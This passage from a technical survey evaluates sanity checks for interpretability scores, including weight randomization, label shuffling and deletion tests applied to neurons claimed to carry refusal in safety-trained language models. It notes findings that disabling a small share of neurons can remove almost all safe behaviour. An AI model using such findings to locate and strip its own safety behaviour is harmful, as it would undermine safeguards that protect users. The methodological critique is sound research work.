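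They give two main reasons to doubt the randomization ranking. One is that noise gets good results. SSIM multiplies a comparison of two patches' average scores by a comparison of their patterns. For patches $A$ and $B$, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, so this factor, and SSIM with it, is close to zero whenever the variances are large compared with $C$. Low similarity counts as success, so a noisy method looks sensitive to the weights even if the noise has nothing to do with them. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are notoriously noisy.

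The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the computation in place. Suppose a random neuron reads a group $L$ of large activations and a group $S$ of small ones, each large one at least $K$ times every small one. If the large group pushes the neuron up, the probability that the small group pushes it up at least as much is no more than

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

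With groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3 percent. Binder and colleagues conclude that regions with strong activations in the last trained layer will probably dominate the output even when every layer above is random, so they will also dominate a faithful saliency map.

Shortcuts between layers preserve even more of a network's output when one layer is randomized. In ResNet-34, whose layers add their results to a running signal, the class scores before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated. A saliency map that hardly changes is then correct, because the network has hardly changed. Transformers have the same kind of shortcut in their residual stream, so randomizing one layer of a language model may also leave its output largely unchanged.

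Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the weights change, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. They recommend the randomization test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the map changes at all. They acknowledge that their blurring test also has limits, because partly blurred images are unnatural. An edge map might also do fairly well on the blurring test when a photograph contains only one object, since blurring that object's edges would damage the prediction for any plausible label.

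### Repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified tests. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing networks. It also randomizes from the input side upwards, so that features from trained early layers can't persist through the random ones. As expected, gradient-based methods did worse than before, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains little of the difference between methods.

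The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, with a share $p_b$ of the pixels in bin $b$, and calculates how much the entropy $\xi$ rises when all the weights are random:

$$\xi=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b,\qquad q=\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

If 90 percent of the pixels fall in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, it rises to 0.69, so $q$ is about 1.1. The idea is that a random network has less definite outputs, so a faithful map should become less orderly too. Using entropy avoids the bias of SSIM, but entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If a map's highlights moved from a cat to a dog and kept the same values, $q$ would be zero. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on two ImageNet classifiers and two smaller networks, and none was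 best in every case.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) addresses a different weakness: nobody knows how similar two maps should be when neither reflects training. It applies IG to a weather model that represents the Earth as a graph, and randomizes all the weights at once with five different seeds. It then compares the trained and random models' maps with the model's input, the trained map with the random maps, and the random maps with each other. In a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the random maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained map. The same pattern held for 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and for the 50 with the largest errors. Because the random models share the architecture and the input, the similarity between their maps shows how much agreement those two produce without training. Interpreting the correlation floor of 0.4 that Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST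 requires this kind of reference.

### Dependence without correctness

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classifies weight randomization as a test of fidelity. This overstates what the test shows, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Suppose a method scored each pixel with a random number generator seeded by the network's weights. Any change in the weights would produce an unrelated map, so the method would pass every test that compares the maps of two networks, including the smooth version. Yet its scores would contain no information about which pixels influenced the prediction. Detecting this failure requires intervening on the pixels themselves.

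## Randomization tests for refusal scores

Researchers can compare a classifier's saliency maps pixel by pixel before and after randomizing its weights, because the input pixels stay the same. Applied to neuron scores, the same test replaces the weights that make up each neuron. Neuron 512 in the trained model and neuron 512 in the randomized model share only their position in a matrix, so their scores will differ regardless of the attribution method.

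Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can randomize only the layers after the scored neuron, or they can randomize the whole model and compare summaries of the finding, such as how much the top neurons' activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either kind of test for a score that ranks refusal neurons. The existing studies randomize the selection of neurons but leave the model unchanged. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compares its candidates with control neurons from the same model, and Eswar and colleagues use random rows, random rows from the same layers, and shuffled ranks. These controls can show that the selected components are unusual within a model that refuses, but not that the same procedure would find nothing in a model that doesn't refuse.

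### A hypothesis test against random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison of summaries into a hypothesis test. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how good the finding looks, and computes it on the trained model. The next step is to make $B$ randomized copies of the model, run the entire analysis again on each, and count how often a random copy does at least as well:

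$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes at every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none were significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment measured how well the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, predict the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors that enter the first layer explained about 45 percent of the variance, and they still explained about 38 percent after passing through random layers. The trained model's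 last layers beat the random layers by about 25 standard deviations, so the test doesn't reject everything.

The experiment with places is probably the best guide to refusal. Harmful requests use words that ordinary requests seldom contain, and a random transformer preserves information about the words in its input. Many neurons in a random model should therefore respond differently to harmful and ordinary requests, by more than chance would explain.

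For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions as $T$. A gradient-based score could also do well on this in a random network because it accurately describes the random function, which would not be a flaw in the score. Using the drop in refusals after ablation would make the test too easy, because a random model never refuses and any trained model with a measurable drop would pass. For the claim that a few neurons carry refusal, a better statistic might be the share of the total effect on the logits of refusal words that comes from the top 0.1 percent of neurons. This share is defined in both the trained and random models and could be the same in both.

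Randomizing all the weights is only one option. The paper lists several others, and each would answer a different question about a refusal score.

| What the researcher changes | What the comparison would reveal about a refusal score |
|---|---|
| All weights | Whether the architecture and the text produce the finding on their own |
| All layers, keeping the trained word vectors | Whether the words in the prompts are enough |
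| One block | Whether the finding depends on what that block learned |
| A random rotation of the residual stream at one layer | Whether the finding depends on how later layers read the stream |
| An earlier training checkpoint in place of the final model | Whether the finding was there before safety training |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the finding depends on which prompts are harmful |

Several of these cost no more than a single forward pass, and none of the changes to weights requires retraining.

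### Interpretable features in random transformers

The most detailed comparison of trained and random language models concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers often evaluate features by automated interpretability. One language model explains a feature from passages where it is active, and a second model uses the explanation to predict whether marked words activated the feature.

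Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used the trained model, the same model before training, and copies in which each weight matrix was replaced with random values of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word vector. In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from the trained version, while the control was near chance. The gap between random and trained versions was wider in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that the score did distinguish them.

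The kind of feature differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while in the trained model they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also defend the random features, arguing that a random network still does something with text, such as preserving its sparse structure, and that an autoencoder may describe this correctly.

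The same defence applies to an older result. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that word attributions computed on untrained classifiers described those classifiers better than random attributions did, and counts this as a failed test. It is a failure only if someone takes such an attribution as evidence that the classifier has learned something.

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model as trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only a little from there, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features. The second result is more worrying because editing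 is supposed to be the stricter test.

For refusal neurons, a feature that responds to one alarming word would be enough to produce a large activation difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Transformers with random weights appear to contain many such features.

### What happens when later layers are random

The definitions of some scores determine how they respond to a change in later layers, so we deduce those responses below instead of measuring them.

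Take a fixed set of texts $D$, including any replies, and a neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. The neuron's activation on every token of $D$ therefore depends on the weights up to layer $\ell$, written $\theta_{\le\ell}$, and on no others. The inputs to Wanda, the length of the write vector and the refusal direction measured at layer $\ell$ have the same property, so

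$$s_j=s_j(\theta_{\le\ell},\,D)$$

for Wanda, write size, projection onto the refusal direction, cosine with that direction, and activation differences. Replace every weight after layer $\ell$ with random numbers, and each of these scores stays exactly as it was, to the last digit. The model, meanwhile, writes gibberish. In the extreme case, a researcher randomizes only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into one number per token of the vocabulary. Every neuron in every layer keeps its score, and so does every ranking, in a model that has lost the ability to refuse.

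For example, the refusal logit in the three-neuron model from earlier was the first coordinate of the stream. Suppose we replace the model's output weights with random ones, so that the logit becomes −0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.2 times the second.

| On harmful prompts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write size, either model | 10 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Projection onto the refusal direction, either model | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
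| Contribution to the refusal logit, original output weights | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to the refusal logit, random output weights | 2 | −1.8 | −0.36 |

The refusal logit is now −0.16 on harmful prompts and 1.94 on harmless ones, so the model is more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Projection still ranks neuron 2 first for promoting refusal, although neuron 2 now suppresses refusal more than any other neuron.

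Binder and colleagues come closest to this argument in print, but they use it to defend unchanged scores. They split an image classifier into a trained lower part and a randomized upper part, and point out that an input that doesn't affect the lower part's output can't affect the classifier's output under any upper part. A faithful method should therefore give that input a low score both before and after randomization. The same reasoning applies to neurons that write nothing, whose scores should stay at zero, but not to a neuron such as neuron 2, whose real contribution changes sign.

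Later layers can still affect the scores indirectly. Wei and colleagues used refusals written by the model itself. A randomized model would write different text, so collecting new replies would change the scores. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, and a randomized model would leave the refused group empty. The choice of layer can also depend on the output, as when *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) keeps the candidate direction with the largest effect on refusal. If a researcher projects neurons onto a direction from a later layer, the scores also depend on the layers in between. In each case the dependence comes from the texts, the labels or the choice of direction, and the formula adds no further dependence once these are fixed.

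### Randomizing the neuron's own weights

Randomizing the scored weights themselves seems to give a stricter test, but several scores pass it only because the weight is part of their formula. A Wanda score multiplies the weight's absolute value by the size of its input, so a new weight gives a new score. Ranking weights by absolute value alone, without any text, would also pass. Part of the old Wanda ranking would survive, however, because the input sizes stay the same. In the down matrix, weights applied to very active neurons would still tend to rank near the top. Similarly, an image remains visible when gradients are multiplied by its pixel values.

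Randomizing the down matrix might hardly change the ranking by write size. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, write vectors filled with random numbers of equal variance all have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percent of the mean. The new ranking is therefore almost exactly a ranking by activation, and it will largely agree with the original ranking wherever activation dominated the original.

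Projection has a subtler problem, which arises if the refusal direction is measured after the neuron's own block. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the average harmful and harmless streams just before the block adds its output, and $\Delta a_k$ the difference in neuron $k$'s average activation. The direction after the block, before scaling, is $\rho=\Delta r+\sum_k\Delta a_k\,d_k$, so

$$d_j\cdot\rho=\Delta a_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert^2+d_j\cdot\Big(\Delta r+\sum_{k\ne j}\Delta a_k\,d_k\Big)$$

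When the write vectors are random, the second term averages to zero, and the first term always has the same sign as $\Delta a_j$. So a neuron that is more active on harmful prompts tends to point along the "refusal direction" even though its write vector is random, because its own write helps define that direction. The contrastive version of the score, $\Delta a_j\,(d_j\cdot\rho)$, therefore has an expected value of at least zero for every neuron in a random block.

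The effect can be large. Suppose a block has 14,336 neurons with write vectors of length one, a typical $\Delta a_k$ is 0.1, and neuron $j$ has a difference of 1. Its own term is 1, while the remaining term has a standard deviation of about 0.24 if $\Delta r$ has length 10, so the neuron would look clearly aligned with refusal. Measuring the direction just before the block removes the neuron's own term.

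Gradient-based scores such as SNIP, integrated gradients and conductance do depend on later layers, because the gradient passes through all of them. Every randomization described here would change these scores, but they would still produce a ranking. SNIP needs only a fixed reply such as "I am sorry" and the gradient of its loss, which can be computed even in a random model that would almost never write those words. The set difference of Wei and colleagues would then return a list of "safety-critical" weights for the random model too, unless the rankings on refusals and ordinary text happened to coincide.

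### What a local score can claim

Scores that ignore later layers have a reasonable defence. Write size and projection measure what a neuron adds to the residual stream at one point. Randomizing later layers does not change the vector the neuron adds, so a correct measurement of that vector should not change either. Sarpong and Commey's statement that an attribution which survives weight randomization "is not explaining the model" is therefore too strong for a score whose stated target is the output of one block.

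The defence holds for claims about what a neuron writes. In both models, neuron 2 adds 3 along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. A monitor that uses activations to recognize harmful requests would work equally well in both, since it doesn't use the later layers. The defence also holds for Wanda's original purpose, which was to preserve one matrix's output.

It doesn't justify the claim that a neuron helps cause refusal, the advice to freeze or strengthen that neuron to protect refusal, or a count of how many neurons refusal depends on. All three concern the model's replies, and a number that is identical in a model that refuses and a model that can't is no evidence about replies. The same problem applies to the monitor of Chen and colleagues, because it predicts whether the reply will be harmful, and the reply depends on the later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*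 calls this error a mismatch between the "estimand", the quantity measured, and the claim.

A researcher can support the causal claim with separate evidence that moving activations along the direction at that layer changes how often this model refuses. The score only divides the block's contribution among its neurons.

### Shuffling harmful and harmless labels

Retraining on shuffled labels, the narrower of the two image tests, can also be done with text classifiers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT on randomized labels and found that the integrated-gradients explanations looked quite different, while their infidelity hardly changed. The direct equivalent for refusal would be to train a base model to refuse an arbitrary half of a set of prompts, regardless of harm. Scores computed on that model could show whether a method finds refusal of harmful requests or any memorized refusal. This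 test would take little compute for a small model, but nobody seems to have published it.

A much cheaper version leaves the model alone and shuffles the labels on the calibration prompts. The researcher assigns "harmful" and "harmless" at random, recomputes the contrast, and repeats this many times. With matched pairs, the labels should be exchanged only within each pair, which keeps the topics balanced. If $\delta_i$ is the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts of pair $i$, each shuffle gives

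$$\Delta^{*}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i=\pm1\ \text{at random}$$

Eswar and colleagues use 64 pairs for calibration. If a neuron is higher by exactly 1 on the harmful prompt in every pair, the real average difference is 1 and the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of 0.125.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests whether refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety shift the residual stream in the same direction. It swaps the labels of the two refusal types within matched groups to estimate how similar the shifts would be by chance. Because the test compares residual stream directions between types of refusal, it doesn't show whether any neuron score separates harmful from harmless prompts.

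*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies a randomization test to individual components, though not in a study of refusal. The largest difference in a feature's average activation between two sets of text was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The real maximum should be compared with the shuffled maxima because a search over thousands of features always turns up some large difference. The paper used raw differences because dividing each one by its standard deviation made the results look larger under random labels than under the real ones. This choice also affects the ranking, since the feature with the largest raw difference was only fifteenth by standardized difference.

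A cut-off such as the top 0.1 percent, or *SEAL*'s two standard deviations, will probably select about as many neurons with shuffled labels as with real ones, so the number of selected neurons is not a useful statistic for this test. The refusal direction is also scaled to length one with either set of labels, so the test should compare the length of the difference before scaling.

The shuffle also has to come before every step that uses the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent social roles, found strong evidence for the ordering of roles when the axis stayed fixed and only the labels on the projected roles were shuffled. The evidence was weaker when the axis was also rebuilt for each shuffle, because a rebuilt axis fits its own random labels to some extent. For refusal scores, each shuffle should therefore include recomputing the direction and reselecting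 the layer and neurons.

Passing the test shows that the contrast depends on the labels. It doesn't show that safety training produced the contrast, because the model's weights are the same throughout. A transformer with random weights would probably pass too, since harmful and harmless prompts use different words. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* relabels prompts by the model's behaviour to separate refusal from harmful content, but it keeps only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered, so refusal and harm still coincide perfectly. Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered ones would separate the two, though a model that refuses more than 90 percent of harmful requests leaves few answered ones to compare.

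### The base model as a control

A base model processes text about as well as its chat version, so it can represent harmfulness. This makes it a more demanding control than a random model. If a score gives an equally clear result on the base and chat models, the result doesn't depend on what post-training added.

Base models are an imperfect control, however, because they already refuse some harmful requests, as *Base LLMs refuse too* showed. Their refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. According to a comment on that post, Pythia-12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a bare template that marks the user's and assistant's turns. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, although the commenter called some of these "incompetent refusals". Anyone using a base model as a control should therefore measure its refusal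 rate with the same prompts used to compute the score.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* found similar neurons distinguishing harmful from benign prompts in base models that rarely refused. An activation difference can therefore look much the same whether or not the model refuses, as expected from the random-network results. The finding is consistent with these neurons detecting harmful content and post-training connecting that detection to refusal. It is evidence against identifying refusal neurons by a large activation difference alone.

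The later-layer argument also applies to this comparison. If post-training changed only the layers above a certain point, every local score below that point would be the same in the base and chat models on the same text, even if their replies were very different. In practice, training usually changes all layers a little, so the scores would be close but not equal. Comparing them could still show which neurons write differently after post-training. But a neuron that writes the same vector as before can start to affect refusal if training changes how later layers use that vector, and local scores computed on fixed text would not reflect this.

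## Faithfulness under intervention

The write size, Wanda and projection scores stay the same when the later layers are randomized, so they can't show by themselves whether a neuron affects refusal. To test that, researchers have to change the highly ranked components and see what the model does.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A set of neurons is sufficient for refusal if switching it on makes the model refuse, and necessary if switching it off makes the model stop refusing. Eswar and colleagues call an effect specific if changing the same number of random components in each layer doesn't reproduce it. More commonly, neurons are called specific to refusal if changing them affects refusal and little else.

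A tiny model shows how these properties come apart. Neurons $a$ and $b$ both respond to harmful requests, and neuron $g$ is active in every reply, because the model can't write a sentence without it. Each neuron is either 0 or 1, and the model refuses when

$$g\cdot\max(a,b)=1$$

| Neurons changed | Switched on for a harmless request | Switched off for a harmful request | Effect on other replies |
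|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Model refuses | Model still refuses | None |
| $a$ and $b$ | Model refuses | Model stops refusing | None |
| $g$ | No change, since $g$ is already on | Model stops refusing | Destroys them |

Neuron $a$ is sufficient but not necessary, because $b$ has the same effect. Neuron $g$ is necessary but not sufficient. If the other neurons in its layer have no effect on refusal, switching off a random one wouldn't stop it, so $g$ would pass a test against random neurons even though it has no special connection with refusal.

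A sufficient set is enough for strengthening refusal, but anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism of refusal must also show necessity, which Eswar and colleagues deliberately leave untested. Their terms can mislead, because they call a set sufficient if deleting it has the intended effect. When a language model breaks after they delete its top-ranked components, they count that as sufficiency, though most people would call it necessity, as their own appendix does.

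Some evidence suggests that small sets of neurons can be necessary for safe behaviour. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that disabling 0.2 to 3 percent of neurons can remove almost all safe behaviour. Models trained with the more robust safety method it proposes withstood such damage much better, so whether a set is necessary depends on the training as well as on the score used to pick the set. Necessity is also hard to measure because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

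### Deleting components in both orders

A deletion test removes components in order of their scores and measures the damage. If the scores are accurate, removing the lowest-scoring components first should do little damage, and removing the highest-scoring first should do a lot. Researchers need to test both orders because some models are fragile. If removing any tenth of a model's components ruins it, the damage from removing the top tenth is no evidence for the score.

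For language models, the usual measure of damage is perplexity on ordinary text. If the model gives each correct token $t_i$ a probability $p(t_i)$, given the tokens before it, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has a perplexity of 128,000, and a value above that means the model is confidently wrong.

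Eswar and colleagues combine the two orders into a validity gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{highest removed}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{lowest removed}}$$

A random ranking should have a gap near zero, and a good ranking should have a large positive one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The main objection to deletion tests is that deleting a neuron can put a network into a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ always lies between 4 and 6, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-a)$. On real text the later neuron is always off. Setting $a$ to zero makes it output 3, which gives the layers after it an input that never occurred in training. The damage may be large even if the network's output never depended on where $a$ fell between 4 and 6. Replacing $a$ with its average of 5 avoids the problem in this case.

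One response, developed for image classifiers, is remove and retrain (ROAR). The researcher deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, retrains the network, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the retrained network has learned from images with gaps, any loss should come from the missing information. A later version for text deletes tokens in stages and retrains after each stage.

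Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different network. If two groups of pixels each identify a bird and the original network used only one, a network retrained without that group can learn to use the other, and a correct attribution would appear to have failed. This would be a serious problem for refusal neurons. After enough safety training, a model without its original refusal neurons would probably refuse again using others. The result would show what the remaining neurons can learn rather than what the deleted ones did. Retraining a large model for every score and every level of deletion would also be expensive.

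Eswar and colleagues don't retrain, and they give four reasons why their design already deals with the objection. Both orders involve the same kind of deletion, so any general effect of deletion should cancel when they subtract one perplexity from the other. Random deletion produces almost no positive gap. In the refusal experiment, random rows from the same layers have far less effect than the chosen ones. Finally, they argue that the edited models keep most of their ordinary abilities, at least in some settings.

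The cancellation argument is the weakest of these. Zeroing a row whose output is always close to zero changes almost nothing, while zeroing one with a large, steady output disrupts the model a lot, so the amount of disruption differs between the two orders. Perplexity is also exponential in the loss, so equal disruptions needn't raise it by equal amounts. The comparison with random rows in the same layers is more convincing because it doesn't rely on cancellation.

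### Seven scores on ordinary text

Eswar and colleagues first tested whether the scores can identify components that matter for language in general. They used five base models from three families: LLaMA 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The components were weight rows from attention and feed-forward blocks, about 1.38 million in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The researchers ranked all of a model's rows in one list, set the chosen ones to zero, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining.

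Three of the seven scores use attribution: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients (IG) with 16 steps from a baseline of zero, and a consensus score that averages a row's ranks under the other two. The others are the average size of a row's weights (magnitude), the average size of its output (mean activation), Wanda summed over the row, and random numbers. All but magnitude and the random numbers are computed on 128 short passages. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1 percent on eight tasks before any deletion.

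| Score | Perplexity, lowest 10% removed | Accuracy, lowest 10% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 16 | 58.0% | 66 | 39.2% | 1.54 million |
| IG | 18 | 58.4% | 98 | 38.3% | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 219 | 32.5% | 830 | 29.2% | 8.32 million |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 27.7% | 139,874 | 29.9% | 0.93 million |
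| Wanda | 20,028 | 27.8% | 360,083 | 28.5% | 0.98 million |
| Random | 40,100 | 31.3% | 762,286 | 31.6% | 0.65 million |
| Magnitude | 2.19 million | 30.1% | 1.05 million | 30.8% | 2.03 million |

IG is clearly better than Wanda at finding rows that this model can do without. When a tenth of its rows were removed, the model kept most of its accuracy if IG chose them, but fell to chance, about 28 to 32 percent, if Wanda did.

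Perplexity greatly overstates the case for LRP. Its perplexity of 830 is far below 360,083, but a model with a perplexity of 830 is already broken. At 30 percent removal, accuracy was 29.2 percent with LRP and 31.6 percent with random rows, so neither model could do the tasks. Even at 10 percent, LRP was barely ahead of random deletion. LRP did better on the other models. On Qwen3-8B, removing the tenth of rows that LRP scored lowest reduced accuracy from 64.9 to 55.3 percent, close to the 58.9 percent with IG.

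The validity gap hides this difference between IG and LRP. LRP's gap is six times as large as IG's, but only because removing its top-ranked rows gives the model a perplexity of 8.32 million, compared with 1.40 million for IG. Uniform guessing over Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so both values are worse than chance and the difference between them hardly matters. It is more sensible to compare losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. The gap is then 10.1 for the consensus, 9.6 for IG, 9.2 for LRP, 1.9 for mean activation, 1.0 for Wanda, 0.7 for magnitude and −0.2 for random numbers.

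The choice of layers explains much of LRP's success. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as LRP had, but picked the rows at random. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 459 with the random rows removed and 830 with LRP's. On Qwen3-8B, it was 649 and 724. By their own definition, LRP's low-ranked rows therefore fail the test of specificity on both models. IG passes it easily, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows in the same layers on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 229 against 3,239 on Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the consensus score, which beats them all, and so do not address LRP's failure.

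Rows that both methods rank low do seem to be dispensable. Deleting only the rows in the lowest 30 percent of both lists, roughly a fifth of the model, left perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B at 10.7. The paper also reports that deleting rows chosen by LRP but not by IG gives a lower perplexity than the consensus score, 28 compared with 66, and concludes that disagreement between the methods carries extra information. However, such rows make up only about a tenth of the model. Unless the list was topped up to 30 percent, the fair comparison is with the consensus score at 10 percent removal, where the perplexity is 16.

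### Why Wanda did badly

Wanda was never meant for this task. Sun and colleagues designed it to compare weights within one row, all of which feed the same output. Eswar and colleagues add up the scores in each row and then compare rows from every layer and every kind of matrix:

$$s_i=\sum_j|W_{ij}|\cdot\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical size of input $j$. This sum estimates how large a row's output could be, not how much the rest of the model depends on it. It also has the fault described earlier, that it depends on the units of a neuron's activation.

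Wanda's totals also rise towards the last layers, so its lowest-ranked rows come disproportionately from early layers, on which all later layers depend. That would explain why, in three of the five models, removing the 5 percent of rows that Wanda ranks lowest did more damage than removing a random 5 percent. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 1,398 after removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows and 35 after removing random rows.

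Eswar and colleagues also say that Wanda inverts the order of importance in LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, because removing its lowest 30 percent gave a higher perplexity than removing its highest 30 percent. But at those perplexities the models were useless or nearly so, and random rankings showed the same reversal in four of the five models. When only 5 or 10 percent was removed, removing the highest-ranked part did more damage in both models, as it should. In Qwen3-8B, removing the lowest 5 percent gave a perplexity of 1,398, and removing the highest 5 percent gave 6,857. Wanda's row totals are a poor guide to what can be removed, but the inversion is probably an artifact of comparing models that were already badly damaged.

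Gemma-3-12B is an exception. Removing the 10 percent of rows that scored lowest by Wanda or by mean activation left perplexity and accuracy exactly unchanged, while removing the lowest 10 percent by IG raised perplexity from 19 to 57. This suggests that the rows chosen by Wanda and mean activation take no part in processing text. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so those rows may belong to the part of the model that processes them. Removing the lowest 15 percent by Wanda raised perplexity to about 15,100.

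Wanda gives more reasonable results when used as intended. Wei and colleagues scored individual weights on refusals with Wanda and SNIP, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. The model became slightly safer under two kinds of adversarial pressure. Removing random weights made it less safe, and its accuracy fell below 50 percent once a tenth of the weights were gone. So within rows, the bottom of the ranking does contain weights that refusal doesn't need. The experiment doesn't test the top of the ranking, which claims about safety neurons rely on.

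### Making a model refuse by removing rows

A score that works for language in general may fail for refusal. In their second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse more. They used instruction-tuned versions of the three LLaMA models and Qwen3-8B. The prompts came from the CAST dataset, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones in five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law.

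Their target for attribution is a margin between two kinds of opening word. Let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$ at the end of the prompt, $S$ a list of tokens that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", and $H$ a list of tokens that begin helpful answers, such as "Sure". The margin is

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}z_t-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}z_t$$

according to their algorithm, although their main text uses the largest logit in each list instead of the average. LRP or IG then gives each row $i$ a signed relevance $R_i(x)$. A negative value means that the row pushes towards a helpful answer. They average the size of the negative part over 64 harmful prompts, do the same for the 64 matched harmless ones, and turn each average into a rank between 0 and 1 within its layer. The final score is

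$$s_i=\mathrm{rank}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\mathrm{rank}_i^{\text{harmless}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}_i^{\text{language}}$$

where the last term protects rows that matter for ordinary text. A row that ranks at 0.95 on harmful prompts, 0.30 on harmless ones and 0.40 for language scores 0.45 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. If it also ranked at 0.95 on harmless prompts, it would score −0.20, since it would then favour helpful answers to everything.

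The edit sets the rows with the highest scores to zero. Most of these rows correspond to single neurons. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77.6 percent of the rows in the top 1 percent by LRP score came from the gate or up matrix, where zeroing a row silences one hidden unit. Before the edit, the model refused 48.8 percent of the harmful requests about hate and 2.4 percent of those in the legal domain. The table gives the percentage it refused afterwards.

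| Rows set to zero | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82 | 91 | 49 | 74 | 48 |
| IG | 84 | 84 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Consensus | 85 | 95 | 53 | 80 | 38 |
| Mean activation | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Random | 38 | 30 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Random rows in LRP's layers | 27 | 26 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

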